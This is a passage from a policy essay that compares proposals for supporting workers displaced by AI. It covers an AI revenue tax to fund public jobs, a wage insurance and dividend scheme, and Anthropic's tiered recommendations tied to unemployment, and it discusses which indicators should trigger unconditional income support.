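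Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposes a smaller version without a legal right to a job. A tax on large AI companies would fund grants for housing, infrastructure, and child and elder care, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reports that companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, while unemployment is 5% or less, and higher rates above that level. If taxable AI revenue were $200 billion, the 3% rate would raise $6 billion. At $75,000 a job, the cost Sperling uses, this would pay for 80,000 jobs, about one for every 260 of those 21 million low-paid workers.

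In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) wants the programme to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. That would take a much larger tax if layoffs reached the level Casar fears. A trial would show whether public employers can create useful jobs quickly. *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot* (2026), from Cory Booker's office, describes a bill for such a trial in up to 15 areas with high unemployment.

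#### Insurance with a small dividend

Marinescu proposes two schemes that would run side by side. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. Everyone would get a small cash dividend funded by a tax on the digital sector, and the government could raise the dividend if jobs became scarce across the economy.

The dividend would reach graduates who have never had a job, and the payment system would already exist if the country needed it quickly. But even a small universal payment is expensive. If a UBI of $10,000 a year costs $3 trillion, a dividend of $50 a month costs about $180 billion, more than twice the estimated cost of the wage subsidy. The first scheme would still depend on proving that AI caused a job loss.

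### Anthropic's three levels of disruption

Anthropic (2026) links its recommendations to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main support | Regular income for people who have never had a job? |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, training, tax credits for firms that retain staff, investment accounts | No |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments for basic needs | Yes, after a documented job search |
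| Above historical peaks | Broader payments for basic needs, possibly a UBI or shares in AI companies | Yes |

At the highest level, unemployment benefits would gradually shift from being based on past pay to being the same amount for everyone. Anthropic lists a universal basic income as a candidate but does not yet recommend it.

The company also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if demand for labour fell permanently, by entrenching the link between income and employment. A wage subsidy could do this because employers who pay low wages that the state tops up would lobby to keep it, and the government might have spent years building a payment system that reaches people only through their employers. Yet Anthropic would expand wage insurance, which also pays only people who find a job, at the highest level of disruption.

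Anthropic has a financial interest in this question because it sells the technology that may displace workers, and generous public support could reduce pressure to restrict AI. The company says it would accept higher taxes and would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10%. But the monthly US unemployment rate has reached 10% in only three periods since 1948, so such rules would come very late. With unemployment at today's 4%, a graduate shut out of office work would get an investment account and perhaps some training, but no regular income.

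### What should trigger unconditional support?

The unemployment rate is easy to understand but can understate a shortage of jobs, because it counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose 95 of 100 people in the labour force have jobs and five are unemployed. If ten lose their jobs and six of the unemployed stop looking, the rate rises to 9.6% instead of 15% and stays below Anthropic's second threshold. Anthropic therefore recommends also watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income.

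Support for workers can make unemployment a less reliable sign of whether jobs are running short. If a wage subsidy keeps people in jobs that pay $7.25 an hour, unemployment may stay low while the state pays almost half of their income. Casar's tax has a similar problem if people in the new public jobs count as employed. As the programme hires more people, unemployment falls and the tax rate falls with it, leaving less money to keep employing them. The government could avoid both problems by tracking how many people have jobs without public funding and what employers pay workers before any subsidy.

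Korinek and Juelfs would avoid a single threshold by starting with a small UBI that rises with non-labour income. But a small payment would stay small for a long time. If output doubled and labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, non-labour income would rise to 4.5 times its old level, and a payment of $600 a year would reach only $2,700. To pay more than that, the formula would have to raise the payment faster than non-labour income grows, or start from a much larger amount.

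Data on job vacancies would help distinguish a shortage of jobs from a shortage of people willing to take them. If employers have many low-paid vacancies, a larger wage subsidy could fill them. If vacancies are scarce and the share of adults in unsubsidised work keeps falling for several years, including years when output grows, more of the money should go to people without jobs. Output growth helps rule out a recession, which can also reduce vacancies but usually reduces output too.

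A permanent UBI can reasonably wait several years, because introducing one too early would raise taxes and reduce work while employers still needed people. But someone who has run out of money can't reasonably be expected to wait that long. A basic benefit for anyone looking for work, including people who have never had a job, could start before any trigger is met and increase automatically when jobs become scarce. Automatic rules matter because, as Anthropic notes, existing triggers for longer unemployment benefits can act late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.
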